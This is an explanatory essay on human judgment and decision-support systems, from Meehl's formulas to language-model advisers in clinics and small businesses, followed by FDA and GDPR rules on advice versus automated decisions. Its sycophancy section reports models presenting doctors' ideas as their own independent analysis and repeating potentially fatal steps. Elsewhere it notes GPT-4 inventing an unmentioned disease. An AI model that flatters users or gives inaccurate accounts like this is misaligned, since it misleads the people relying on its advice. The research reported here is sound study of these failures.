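The filtering example points to stopping people from overriding the machine, a remedy that Woods did not favour. A long line of research in psychology supports it for certain decisions. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared how well experts and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as whether a student would succeed on a course or a released prisoner would reoffend. He found about 20 studies, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts.

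Later reviews mostly agree. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. The two performed about equally well in the rest, which still favors the formula if it costs less.

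The formulas' main advantage was consistency, since a formula gives a fact the same weight every time, while a tired or distracted expert may not. The formulas were also fitted to recorded outcomes, so they gave weight to facts that had predicted those outcomes. They contained no deep knowledge of their subjects.

Meehl recognised that a person may know something the formula leaves out. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this evening, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But people, like the users who rejected 15% of the system's right answers, too often override the formula for reasons that feel special but usually make no difference to the outcome.

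Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, describe an experiment by Leli and Filskov that tested both roles. The task was to identify patients with a progressive brain disorder from their test results.

| Who judged the cases | Correct |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 83% |
| Inexperienced clinicians alone | 63% |
| Experienced clinicians alone | 58% |
| Inexperienced clinicians who saw the formula's result | 68% |
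| Experienced clinicians who saw the formula's result | 75% |

The formula helped both groups, but neither did as well as the formula alone. The advice raised the experienced clinicians' accuracy by 17 percentage points, so the support role looks successful when compared with unaided judgment. But a hospital that cared only about this diagnosis would have done better to use the formula directly.

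Evidence from equipment repair also challenges Woods. *The Problem of Diagnostic Aiding*, a report on diagnostic aids for modern weapons systems, cites evidence that students with 12 hours of training and a step-by-step aid could find faults at least as well as experienced technicians. The students resembled the passive users Woods worried about. Their success is compatible with the trouble that Roth and colleagues observed if the aid's writers had foreseen the faults and described each step so clearly that the students had little to interpret. Where that is possible, a company may reasonably prefer cheap users with good instructions, but it then depends on those instructions when an unforeseen fault occurs.

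Meehl's research and Woods's argument both imply that a person who receives a finished answer and may override it can do worse than the machine alone. Meehl's followers would remove the override, while Woods would give the person a different job. The formula's advantage is well established for predictions that people make repeatedly and can later check, and EXGAME's success with operational decisions fits this pattern. But a company choosing a strategy has few comparable cases from which to derive a formula, and its managers may disagree about which outcome the formula should predict.

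### Human–AI combinations in 106 experiments

In 2019, Duan, Edwards and Dwivedi noted that many writers wanted AI to support people rather than replace them, and that this preference needed more rigorous evidence. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), supplied much of that evidence by combining 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. Malone had helped propose expert support systems in the 1980s.

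On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss is small but probably real. This is a demanding comparison, though, and combinations did better on average than people alone, so AI advice usually helped the people who received it, as the formula had helped the clinicians.

People and AI together tended to do better than people alone when people were the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In an experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In one on detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. People who were good at the task seem to have been better at deciding when to trust the AI.

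This pattern counts against filtering as a permanent arrangement. The AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than those of 2026, and as systems improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews. Explanations may not solve the problem. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in joint performance between experiments with and without AI explanations. Woods wondered in 1985 how explanations would affect people's ability to filter, and this evidence suggests that the effect is small or inconsistent.

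Vaccaro and colleagues also separated tasks in which people chose among given options from tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image. Combinations of people and AI showed an average loss on decision tasks and did significantly better on creation tasks, where the average result was a gain. Only about a tenth of the measurements came from creation tasks, so the gain is much less certain than the loss on decisions. The gain is plausible, though, because a person writing a report with an AI can leave the first draft to the machine and add what only they know, whereas someone deciding whether a review is fake can do little except agree or disagree with the AI.

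The distinction between decision tasks and creation tasks is different from the one between structured and unstructured decisions. Experimenters normally need a correct answer to score a choice, so most of the decision tasks had one. The average loss is therefore good evidence about judging reviews or reading scans, but little evidence about choices that depend on a person's aims. An unstructured decision also includes a large creative part, because somebody has to think of the options.

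For the shop owners choosing a new market, these results favour dividing the decision between them and the program. If the program forecasts sales more accurately than the owners do, they will probably make its forecasts worse by adjusting them, unless they know an important fact that it lacks, such as that a competitor is about to close. They can also help by adding markets that the program left off the list. The owners still have to decide how much risk to accept, because even an accurate forecast cannot settle that.

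## Language models as advisers to doctors and business owners

The shop owners could now put their whole question to one program, a large language model such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers train a language model on billions of words of text to predict how a text continues, then train it further to follow written instructions. *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* explains that most earlier machine-learning programs could do only the task they were trained for, while a language model can handle many tasks without special training.

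A language model stores whatever it has learned about meningitis in billions of numbers that also affect what it writes about unrelated subjects. It has no separate knowledge base that an expert could read and correct, as MYCIN's builders could when they printed RULE545. A doctor can describe a patient to the model in ordinary sentences. A doctor who asks for the diagnosis is using the model as an expert system, but if the doctor then asks for the best arguments against that diagnosis, the same model becomes an advisory system.

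### The classic limitations in 2026

Builders of language-model advisers no longer need to spend years collecting knowledge that is already in writing, as QMR's builders did. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* reports that recent models often do better than expert clinicians on standard tests of clinical reasoning. But a model can't learn from text what nobody wrote down, such as how much space a particular factory has free. Its knowledge also depends on where the text came from. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, warn that most training data come from rich countries' health systems and may not suit a clinic in Nairobi well.

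Documents to consult can fill some gaps in a language model's knowledge. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before a language model answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA and tested it on skin cases published after the models' training had ended. The search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5%, and that of Gemma 3, a weaker model, from 37.5% to 60.2%. These figures cover only the 437 of 998 questions for which the search found enough material.

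Language models are brittle in a different way from earlier advisory systems. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, first used decision trees that displayed reminders for common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that such rule-based systems struggled with the variety of situations staff met each day, and Penda moved to a language model. A language model will respond to almost any case, but its mistakes can be as fluent as its correct answers. NEJM Clinician notes that models still make things up confidently instead of indicating that they lack an answer. INTERNIST-1's developers could check whether a disease was missing from their profiles, but no one can list the gaps in a language model's knowledge.

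Digital's staff changed XCON's rules constantly, but they knew which ones they had changed. A hospital that uses a language model has no rules to maintain, but it may not know when the model changes. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* tracked GPT-4's answers to practice questions for the British medical licensing exam. The model improved significantly over 18 months, but the researchers could not tell why, because OpenAI updated it without public disclosure.

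Like hand-written systems, language models can repeat their mistakes. A user can correct a model during a conversation, but it may make the same mistake with the next user unless someone stores the correction or retrains the model.

Users can ask a language model to work in a different way, so the old complaint about a single fixed reasoning method no longer holds. Explanations have improved less than they seem to have. A language model can give reasons for anything, in as much detail as the user wants, but unlike the rules that MYCIN displayed, those reasons are more generated text and may not describe how the program reached its answer. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians often distrusted language models because they could not see how the models gathered the evidence for a diagnosis. Citations partly solve this problem. Physicians who checked CORA's sources judged that 61%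 of them supported the answer.

### Two trials with GPT-4

Ethan Goh of Stanford University and colleagues ran two randomized trials of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced with much stronger models. In the first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. All of them could use their normal resources, such as medical websites, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases came from the 105 that Berner and colleagues had used to test QMR and competing programs in 1994. These cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers.

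Each case had a correct diagnosis, but most of the points were for reasoning. The physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earned 1 point, plus up to 2 for the findings in favor of it and up to 2 for the findings against it. This part was therefore worth up to 15 points, while the final diagnosis was worth 2.

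The other trial dealt with management, the doctor's term for deciding what to do about a patient. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* that such decisions often have no right answer. For example, if a scan happens to reveal a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung, the doctor might order an immediate biopsy for someone unlikely to come back, but order only repeat scans for someone already close to death. The 92 physicians in this trial each worked on up to five cases. They received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers.

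| | Diagnosis trial | Management trial |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with normal resources | 74% | 35.7% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Adjusted gain from GPT-4, in percentage points | 2 (95% CI −4 to 8) | 6.5 (95% CI 2.7 to 10.2) |
| Adjusted change in time per case | 82 seconds less (not significant) | 119 seconds more |

The scores in the first column are medians and those in the second are means, and the two scales are not comparable.

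In the diagnosis trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. They may have written poor prompts, held on to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations. The researchers had also refined their own prompt before they ran the model alone. Some of GPT-4's lead may reflect thoroughness, since a physician who recognises a disease may not list every finding against the alternatives.

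The management trial also included some questions about diagnosis. The language model raised physicians' scores by 12.1 points on those questions and by 6.1 points on questions about management decisions. This is evidence against the idea that a model helps doctors more when a question has no single answer, although the estimate for diagnosis is imprecise (95% CI 3.1 to 21). *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that the trials' different results could come from the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way physicians used the model.

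### How a rubric marks an open question

To score answers to questions without a right answer, the researchers formed a panel for each case with one member of their own team, two generalists and two specialists. In successive rounds, the panel revised a list of points that would earn credit until its members agreed. The supplement to the published version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, includes one of these rubrics.

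A 72-year-old woman is recovering from emergency gallbladder surgery. On the fourth day her heart beats irregularly for two hours, which can be a sign of stroke risk. A blood thinner would lower that risk but make bleeding more likely. The physician has to decide whether to recommend one and has to explain what would influence the decision.

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Yes, start the blood thinner | 2 |
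| The patient's preferences or tolerance of risk | 2 |
| A standard score for the risk of stroke | 2 |
| Up to three other factors, such as a score for the risk of bleeding | 3 |

The panel gave seven of the nine points for relevant considerations and two for answering "yes", so a physician who weighed everything and decided against the drug could still score 7. This is a sensible way to mark a question on which good doctors differ, but it still treats "yes" as the correct answer. One physician in the supplement preferred to wait because the operation was recent and the episodes had been short. The physician earned no points for that decision, though a different panel might have accepted it.

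Physicians also score higher on the rubric for mentioning the patient's preferences, since there is no patient to ask. In a hospital, the decision could depend on whether she feared a stroke or a haemorrhage more. A language model can list such factors well because doctors have often written about them, but a doctor cannot learn what this woman wants from even a complete list.

GPT-4's own answer to the case shows another weakness of the scoring. Part of the reason it gave for its choice of drug was the patient's "CKD stage II", a mild kidney disease that the case never mentions. The panel had approved that drug, and the rubric took off no points for the invented disease. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the trial's scoring did not penalize wrong statements.

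Longer answers also scored higher, by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports that the model's benefit falls from 6.5 points to 3.7 (95% CI 0.7 to 6.7) after adjusting for length. The adjustment could hide some real benefit, because a physician who thinks of more will usually write more. Raters separately judged that 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of the others could have caused severe harm. The trial is therefore good evidence that the model helped physicians cover more of what experts consider relevant, but weaker evidence that patients would have received more suitable treatment.

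### A redesigned adviser and a trial in working clinics

Several members of the Stanford group suspected that the plain chatbot was part of the problem. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave GPT-4 written instructions to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise every diagnosis on either list. These instructions made the chatbot a differential critic. ONCOCIN's builders had needed to add medical knowledge to turn their system into one, but Everett and colleagues did not retrain the model.

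The trial, published in 2026, used the cases and scoring method of the earlier diagnosis trial. Of its 70 physicians, 43 answered each case before seeing the model's analysis, and 27 saw the analysis first. Physicians using only normal resources scored 75%. The score was 82% when the model gave a second opinion and 85% when physicians saw its analysis first, but the difference between those two scores could be due to chance. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly higher than the scores of physicians who used it.

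Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the redesign. This is plausible because unaided physicians scored almost the same in both trials, but none of the 70 physicians used the plain chatbot for comparison. The 75% also came from the 43 physicians' first answers, so a second look at the case may explain part of their gain. After they reviewed the model's analysis, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

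Written cases leave out most of what happens in a clinic. Agweyu and colleagues tested a language model in routine care at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The staff were clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the model, which read their notes during the visit and raised a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful. The officers did not have to ask for its comments and were free to ignore them.

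The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Reviewers found better notes and more appropriate treatment plans in the group with the model. Treatment failed for only about one patient in 50 in either group, so even good advice could not have prevented many failures.

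The officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts rated 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Making the advice more accurate would do little for officers who disregard it.

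### An adviser for Kenyan businesses

Business owners find it even harder than doctors do to check advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and gave a randomly chosen group access to a GPT-4 assistant. These owners could ask it about any business problem during the five-month experiment. An early abstract calls their problems "unstructured business decisions", which matches Gorry and Morton's use of "unstructured". The researchers could measure revenue and profit, so they did not need a rubric.

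They found no significant average effect on either. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made owners who had been doing poorly before the experiment do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The gap between the groups was more than 0.2 standard deviations. Both percentages come from dividing the sample into smaller groups, and the second is less certain.

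Strong and weak owners seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice. The researchers attribute the gap between them to which advice they followed. Suppose the assistant advises two café owners to cut prices, advertise, start deliveries or drop dishes that sell slowly. An owner who knows that most customers live nearby and would pay more might drop the slow dishes. Another, who has little idea which dishes make money, might cut prices because that is easiest, and then lose money on every meal.

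In Gorry and Morton's terms, the assistant helped with design by supplying options and left choice to the owner. The weakest players had been especially reluctant to use ADGAME. In Kenya, access to advice apparently left the weaker owners worse off. With a single firm recommendation, they would not have had to choose among options, but the assistant would have needed as much information about the café as a good owner has. It might have helped more by asking what each dish cost to make before suggesting anything.

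### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) imagines two friends with good judgment. Bluster always gives an answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller thinks most decision aids resemble Bluster. He proposes aids that work like Prudence, an approach he calls "evaluative AI". (He is not one of the Millers who built QMR and ATTENDING.)

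Miller's example is a program that helps a doctor identify a mark on a patient's skin. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the program lists the evidence for it, such as scarring and occasional bleeding, and the evidence against it, such as an asymmetric shape and a recent change of colour. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way. A critiquing system also responds to the user's idea, but Miller's program would give the same detail on the options the user has not chosen.

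Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists to support this design. Trainees who stuck with their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

He intends the method for important decisions that come up rarely enough to leave time for thought. It will probably require more mental effort than a recommendation, and he concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. The method also does not help establish what matters to the people affected by a decision, such as how much risk the shop owners will accept.

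Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that measures how strongly each fact counts. The weight of a fact x for a hypothesis h is

log [P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false)]

Suppose the hypothesis is that a house is cheap. If 60% of cheap houses are more than 50 years old, compared with 20% of other houses, old age has a weight of log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 in favour. If 30% of cheap houses have a fireplace, compared with 60% of others, a fireplace has a weight of log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69. An old house with a fireplace gets a total of 0.41, which is weak support. Adding the weights treats the two facts as independent. If old houses usually have fireplaces, the total will be misleading, as INTERNIST-1's scores were when findings were related.

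In their main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction with the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for all three prices |
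|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the model when it was wrong | 74% | 53% |
| Different answer from the model when it was right | 18% | 24% |

People who saw all the evidence gave better estimates overall and took no longer. But they still followed misleading evidence. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed firmly to a medium price, and everyone chose medium.

The result depends heavily on how often the model was wrong. Using the unrounded figures, seeing all the evidence prevents 20.6 bad agreements for every 100 wrong predictions but causes 6.6 bad disagreements for every 100 right ones. If people behaved the same way with a better model, the two effects would cancel out when its accuracy p satisfied

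6.6 × p = 20.6 × (1 − p)

which gives a p of about 76%. Above that, the plain prediction would lead to fewer mistakes of these two kinds. The true threshold is probably lower, because someone who rejects a wrong price can still pick the other wrong one. As models improve, Miller's design will therefore be harder to justify by accuracy alone on questions that have an answer. The case for it is stronger where the user's aims affect the choice, which pricing houses did not test.

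In a later experiment, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they accepted a theme. Those who only explored the evidence needed about as much as those who worked alone, and took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got a plain recommendation.

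Benk and Miller call the lower standard a "hidden bias". It would be dangerous when identifying a criminal suspect, where accepting a false match could send someone to prison. It is less clearly a fault in the word task, because the people who worked alone were very cautious about accepting themes, and the lower standard brought the others closer to neutral.

Evidence can also persuade people of a wrong answer, as Chanda and colleagues found with CORA. They asked 46 physicians to answer 16 questions each about skin conditions, then showed them CORA's answers with sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but while the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, they also abandoned 23 right ones.

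When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought that none of the sources supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the mistakes that came with convincing sources may have been more plausible anyway. The physicians were also relying on a cue that usually works, since CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who checked a question found a supporting source, and 66% of the time otherwise.

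CORA displayed evidence for only one answer, so the experiment did not test Miller's proposal. Showing sources for the rival answers might have protected some of the physicians who changed their minds. But a language model can write a persuasive case for almost any option, so users would still have to judge which cases are weak. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) suggest that programs should formally represent which arguments support or attack which others, and that several models should contribute arguments. This would make the reasoning easier to contest, but so far it is a research plan.

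### Models that agree too readily

An adviser who hears the user's opinion first may repeat it. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a language model's tendency to agree with its user, whether or not the user is right. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied a form that is harder to notice, in which the model presents the doctor's ideas as part of its own independent analysis.

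One study tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at 21 settings in all, on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first analysed each case alone. It then received the same case with notes from an imaginary doctor and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one version, the doctor was an expert whose list of diagnoses included the correct one. In another, the doctor had missed the correct diagnosis and proposed unsuitable next steps.

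The expert's notes made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the correct diagnosis, though they could have done this just by copying it from the notes. The misleading notes made them 5.4 points less likely to include it on average, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o, an older model, dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting showed no drop. Newer models that reason at length before answering were generally harder to mislead, but they could still be misled. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the doctor's proposed steps that could have killed the patient, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their high reasoning settings.

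Real physicians had a similar effect on the model in the trial by Everett and colleagues. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list in 48% of the sampled cases when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the model did.

A second opinion loses much of its value if it partly copies the first. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time about a question with two possible answers, and a model working independently is right 80% of the time. They are both right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%, so when they agree, they are right 56/62, or 90%, of the time. If the model instead copies the doctor in half the cases, they agree more often, in 81% of cases, but the shared answer is right only 63/81, or 78%, of the time. Agreement should then reassure the doctor only a little, because the doctor alone was already right 70% of the time.

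Careful users are especially exposed to the risk that a language model will repeat their own opinion back to them. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* describes general practice trainees in Germany who typically worked out their own diagnosis before asking a language model to check it. One explained, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Thinking first protects trainees from copying the model, but if they then type in their diagnosis, the model may simply agree with it. ONCOCIN avoided this problem because it worked out a treatment independently.

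Builders can make a language model equally independent by having it finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's opinion and by keeping that first analysis on the screen. Lopez and colleagues tested other remedies. Telling the model that the doctor was unsure restored accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert ones. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%. In longer exchanges, some models gave way to almost any argument, while others were dogmatic. Making models stubborn would not be a solution, because a doctor who has noticed something the model missed needs to be able to change its answer.

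The researchers in these experiments could recognise excessive agreement because they knew the diagnosis, but the shop owners have no correct answer to compare with. If they say they hope for market B and the model recommends it, the recommendation may be excessive agreement or may correctly account for their appetite for risk. They could test this by describing the same markets in two separate conversations, once as supporters of market B and once as sceptics. The recommendation may reasonably change if their aims do, but the sales forecast should stay the same.

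## How US and EU law separate advice from decisions

Whether a program advises or decides can also determine which legal rules apply to it. In the United States, some medical software is not regulated as a medical device if it only supports a professional's judgment. In the European Union, people have a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a computer makes alone. The two rules separate advice from decisions differently, so a program can count as advisory under one but not the other.

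### Four conditions for exempt medical software

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and can require a company to obtain clearance or approval before selling one. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance to industry, sets out four conditions from the Act. Software is exempt only if its maker intends it to meet all of them:

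1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns and signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

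The conditions about data have little to do with whether software advises or decides. A program that examines a photograph of a skin mark and ranks the possible diagnoses is a device, even if the doctor chooses among them and can see the reasons. Software that analyses a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is also a device, because the series counts as a pattern, whereas a single blood glucose result counts as medical information. The Act also excludes some blood transfusion software from the exemption, possibly including a modern version of AIDA.

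The condition about recommendations covers only advice to professionals. A program that tells diabetic patients how much insulin to take is therefore a device, however well it explains the dose.

### What a doctor must be able to review

The FDA recommends that developers meet the review condition by stating who should use the software and for which patients, identifying the data it needs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also display the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing. A doctor could then notice, for example, that the supporting studies included nobody over 80. MYCIN would have supplied only part of this information, because it could display a rule but not the evidence behind a figure such as 0.75.

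Two of the FDA's examples illustrate this condition. One program ranks cancer treatments for a doctor and the other ranks depression treatments, both by searching a database of clinical studies. The cancer program gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and explains the ranking, so it is exempt. The depression program leaves out the full reports and does not identify the best-matching studies, so it is a device.

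Language models don't fit this condition well. In its previous guidance, the FDA (2022) asked for a summary of the "logic or methods" behind a recommendation. It now recommends a summary of the general approach, with detail suited to the user, which is easier to write for a model whose logic nobody can fully state. But the FDA still thinks doctors should be able to see how the logic applied to their patient. A language model's own explanation may not show this, though links to sources, like CORA's, at least give the doctor something to check.

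### One recommendation or several

The 2022 guidance was stricter about software that gives a single answer.

| Type of software | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one specific recommendation | Fails the recommendation condition | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
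| Predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease | Fails the recommendation condition | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if the software meets the other conditions |
| Supports an urgent decision | Fails the recommendation and review conditions | Fails the review condition |

The FDA issued the revision on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a corrected version, which deleted leftover references to urgent decisions from the recommendation condition.

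In 2022 the FDA justified its rule by citing automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It thought doctors would be more likely to accept a suggestion without considering other information if they received one answer rather than a list. The house-price experiment supports this only indirectly, because it compared a single prediction with evidence alone, not with a list of recommendations.

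The old rule made little sense when a patient had only one suitable treatment. A developer could have satisfied it by adding two poor options to the list, which would have made the program look more like an adviser without improving its advice. The 2026 policy is closer to the distinction between structured and unstructured decisions because it allows a single answer when there is only one good one.

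It is harder to say when there is "only one option," and the FDA seems to use the phrase loosely in two of its examples. In one, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This is close to MYCIN's task, on which specialists often disagreed. In the other, software recommends either conservative care or a referral to a surgeon for chronic back pain, a choice on which good doctors could also differ.

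The change is also less secure than an exemption, because the FDA still considers software that gives a single recommendation to be legally a device. The agency has said only that it does not intend to enforce the rules, and it could reverse that policy without a change in the law.

### Two imagined products

Suppose one company sells a program for kidney specialists. For a patient with kidney failure, it lists dialysis in hospital, dialysis at home, a transplant and care without dialysis. Beside each option it shows what the guideline requires and how the patient compares, and it warns that the record contains no recent heart test. Another company sells a program for emergency departments that checks patients' records for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and displays the message "Sepsis: start antibiotics now."

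| Condition | Kidney program | Sepsis program |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met | Met if it uses separate test results and not a continuous stream of readings |
| Medical information | Met | Met |
| Recommendations to a professional | Met, because it offers options | Not met, because it issues a directive |
| Basis open to review | Met, if the company also describes how it built and tested the program | Not met, because the doctor has no time to review it |

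The kidney program is exempt, and the sepsis program is a device. The new policy on single recommendations doesn't exempt the sepsis program, even if antibiotics are the only appropriate treatment, because the software must still meet the review condition. Adding a full explanation wouldn't meet that condition, since the doctor would have no time to read it. If the program offered three antibiotics to choose from, it might satisfy the recommendation condition but would still fail the review condition.

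A sepsis program that gives a fast, accurate alarm could save more lives than one that gives a careful list of options. Regulating the program as a medical device lets the FDA do some of the checking that the doctor has no time for.

### Did the FDA go beyond the law?

The main criticism of the 2022 guidance was that the FDA had added conditions that were not in the Act. The Act covers software that provides recommendations and does not mention the number of recommendations or the urgency of the decision. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports the critics' view that the FDA's limits on both discouraged innovation. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on clinical decision support* (2024), a senator asked what evidence the agency had reviewed on automation bias and whether it had any reports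 of harm to patients.

The FDA has a good answer to the objection about urgency. Under the Act, the maker must not intend the doctor to rely primarily on the recommendation, and a doctor with two minutes to act has little choice but to do so. The agency's position on single recommendations is weaker, because a doctor with enough time can review the reasons for one option as easily as the reasons for four. The 2026 revision mainly relaxed this position. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without seeking public comment. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

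### Article 22 and a refused loan

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

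The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a score produced by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender had turned down a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which facts it had used and how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

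SCHUFA was claiming, in effect, to run an advisory system. The German data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint, she appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the CJEU. The judges considered three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble states that a decision "may include a measure" affecting a person. The judges thought this broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.
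- It must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation was automated.
- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The court ruled that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court applied the "solely automated" condition to SCHUFA's calculation, not to the bank's procedure, so the score could still count as a decision even if a bank employee signed every refusal.

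The judges also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information that the GDPR requires about the logic of an automated decision. The bank would have to provide it if its own refusal was automated, but it generally wouldn't have that information, so nobody could explain the refusal to her. This is a strong answer to SCHUFA's argument that any harm comes from the lender's independent decision, as National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring* summarises it.

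The ruling meant that SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions, but it did not make credit scoring illegal. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a German law on scoring provided a valid exception.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

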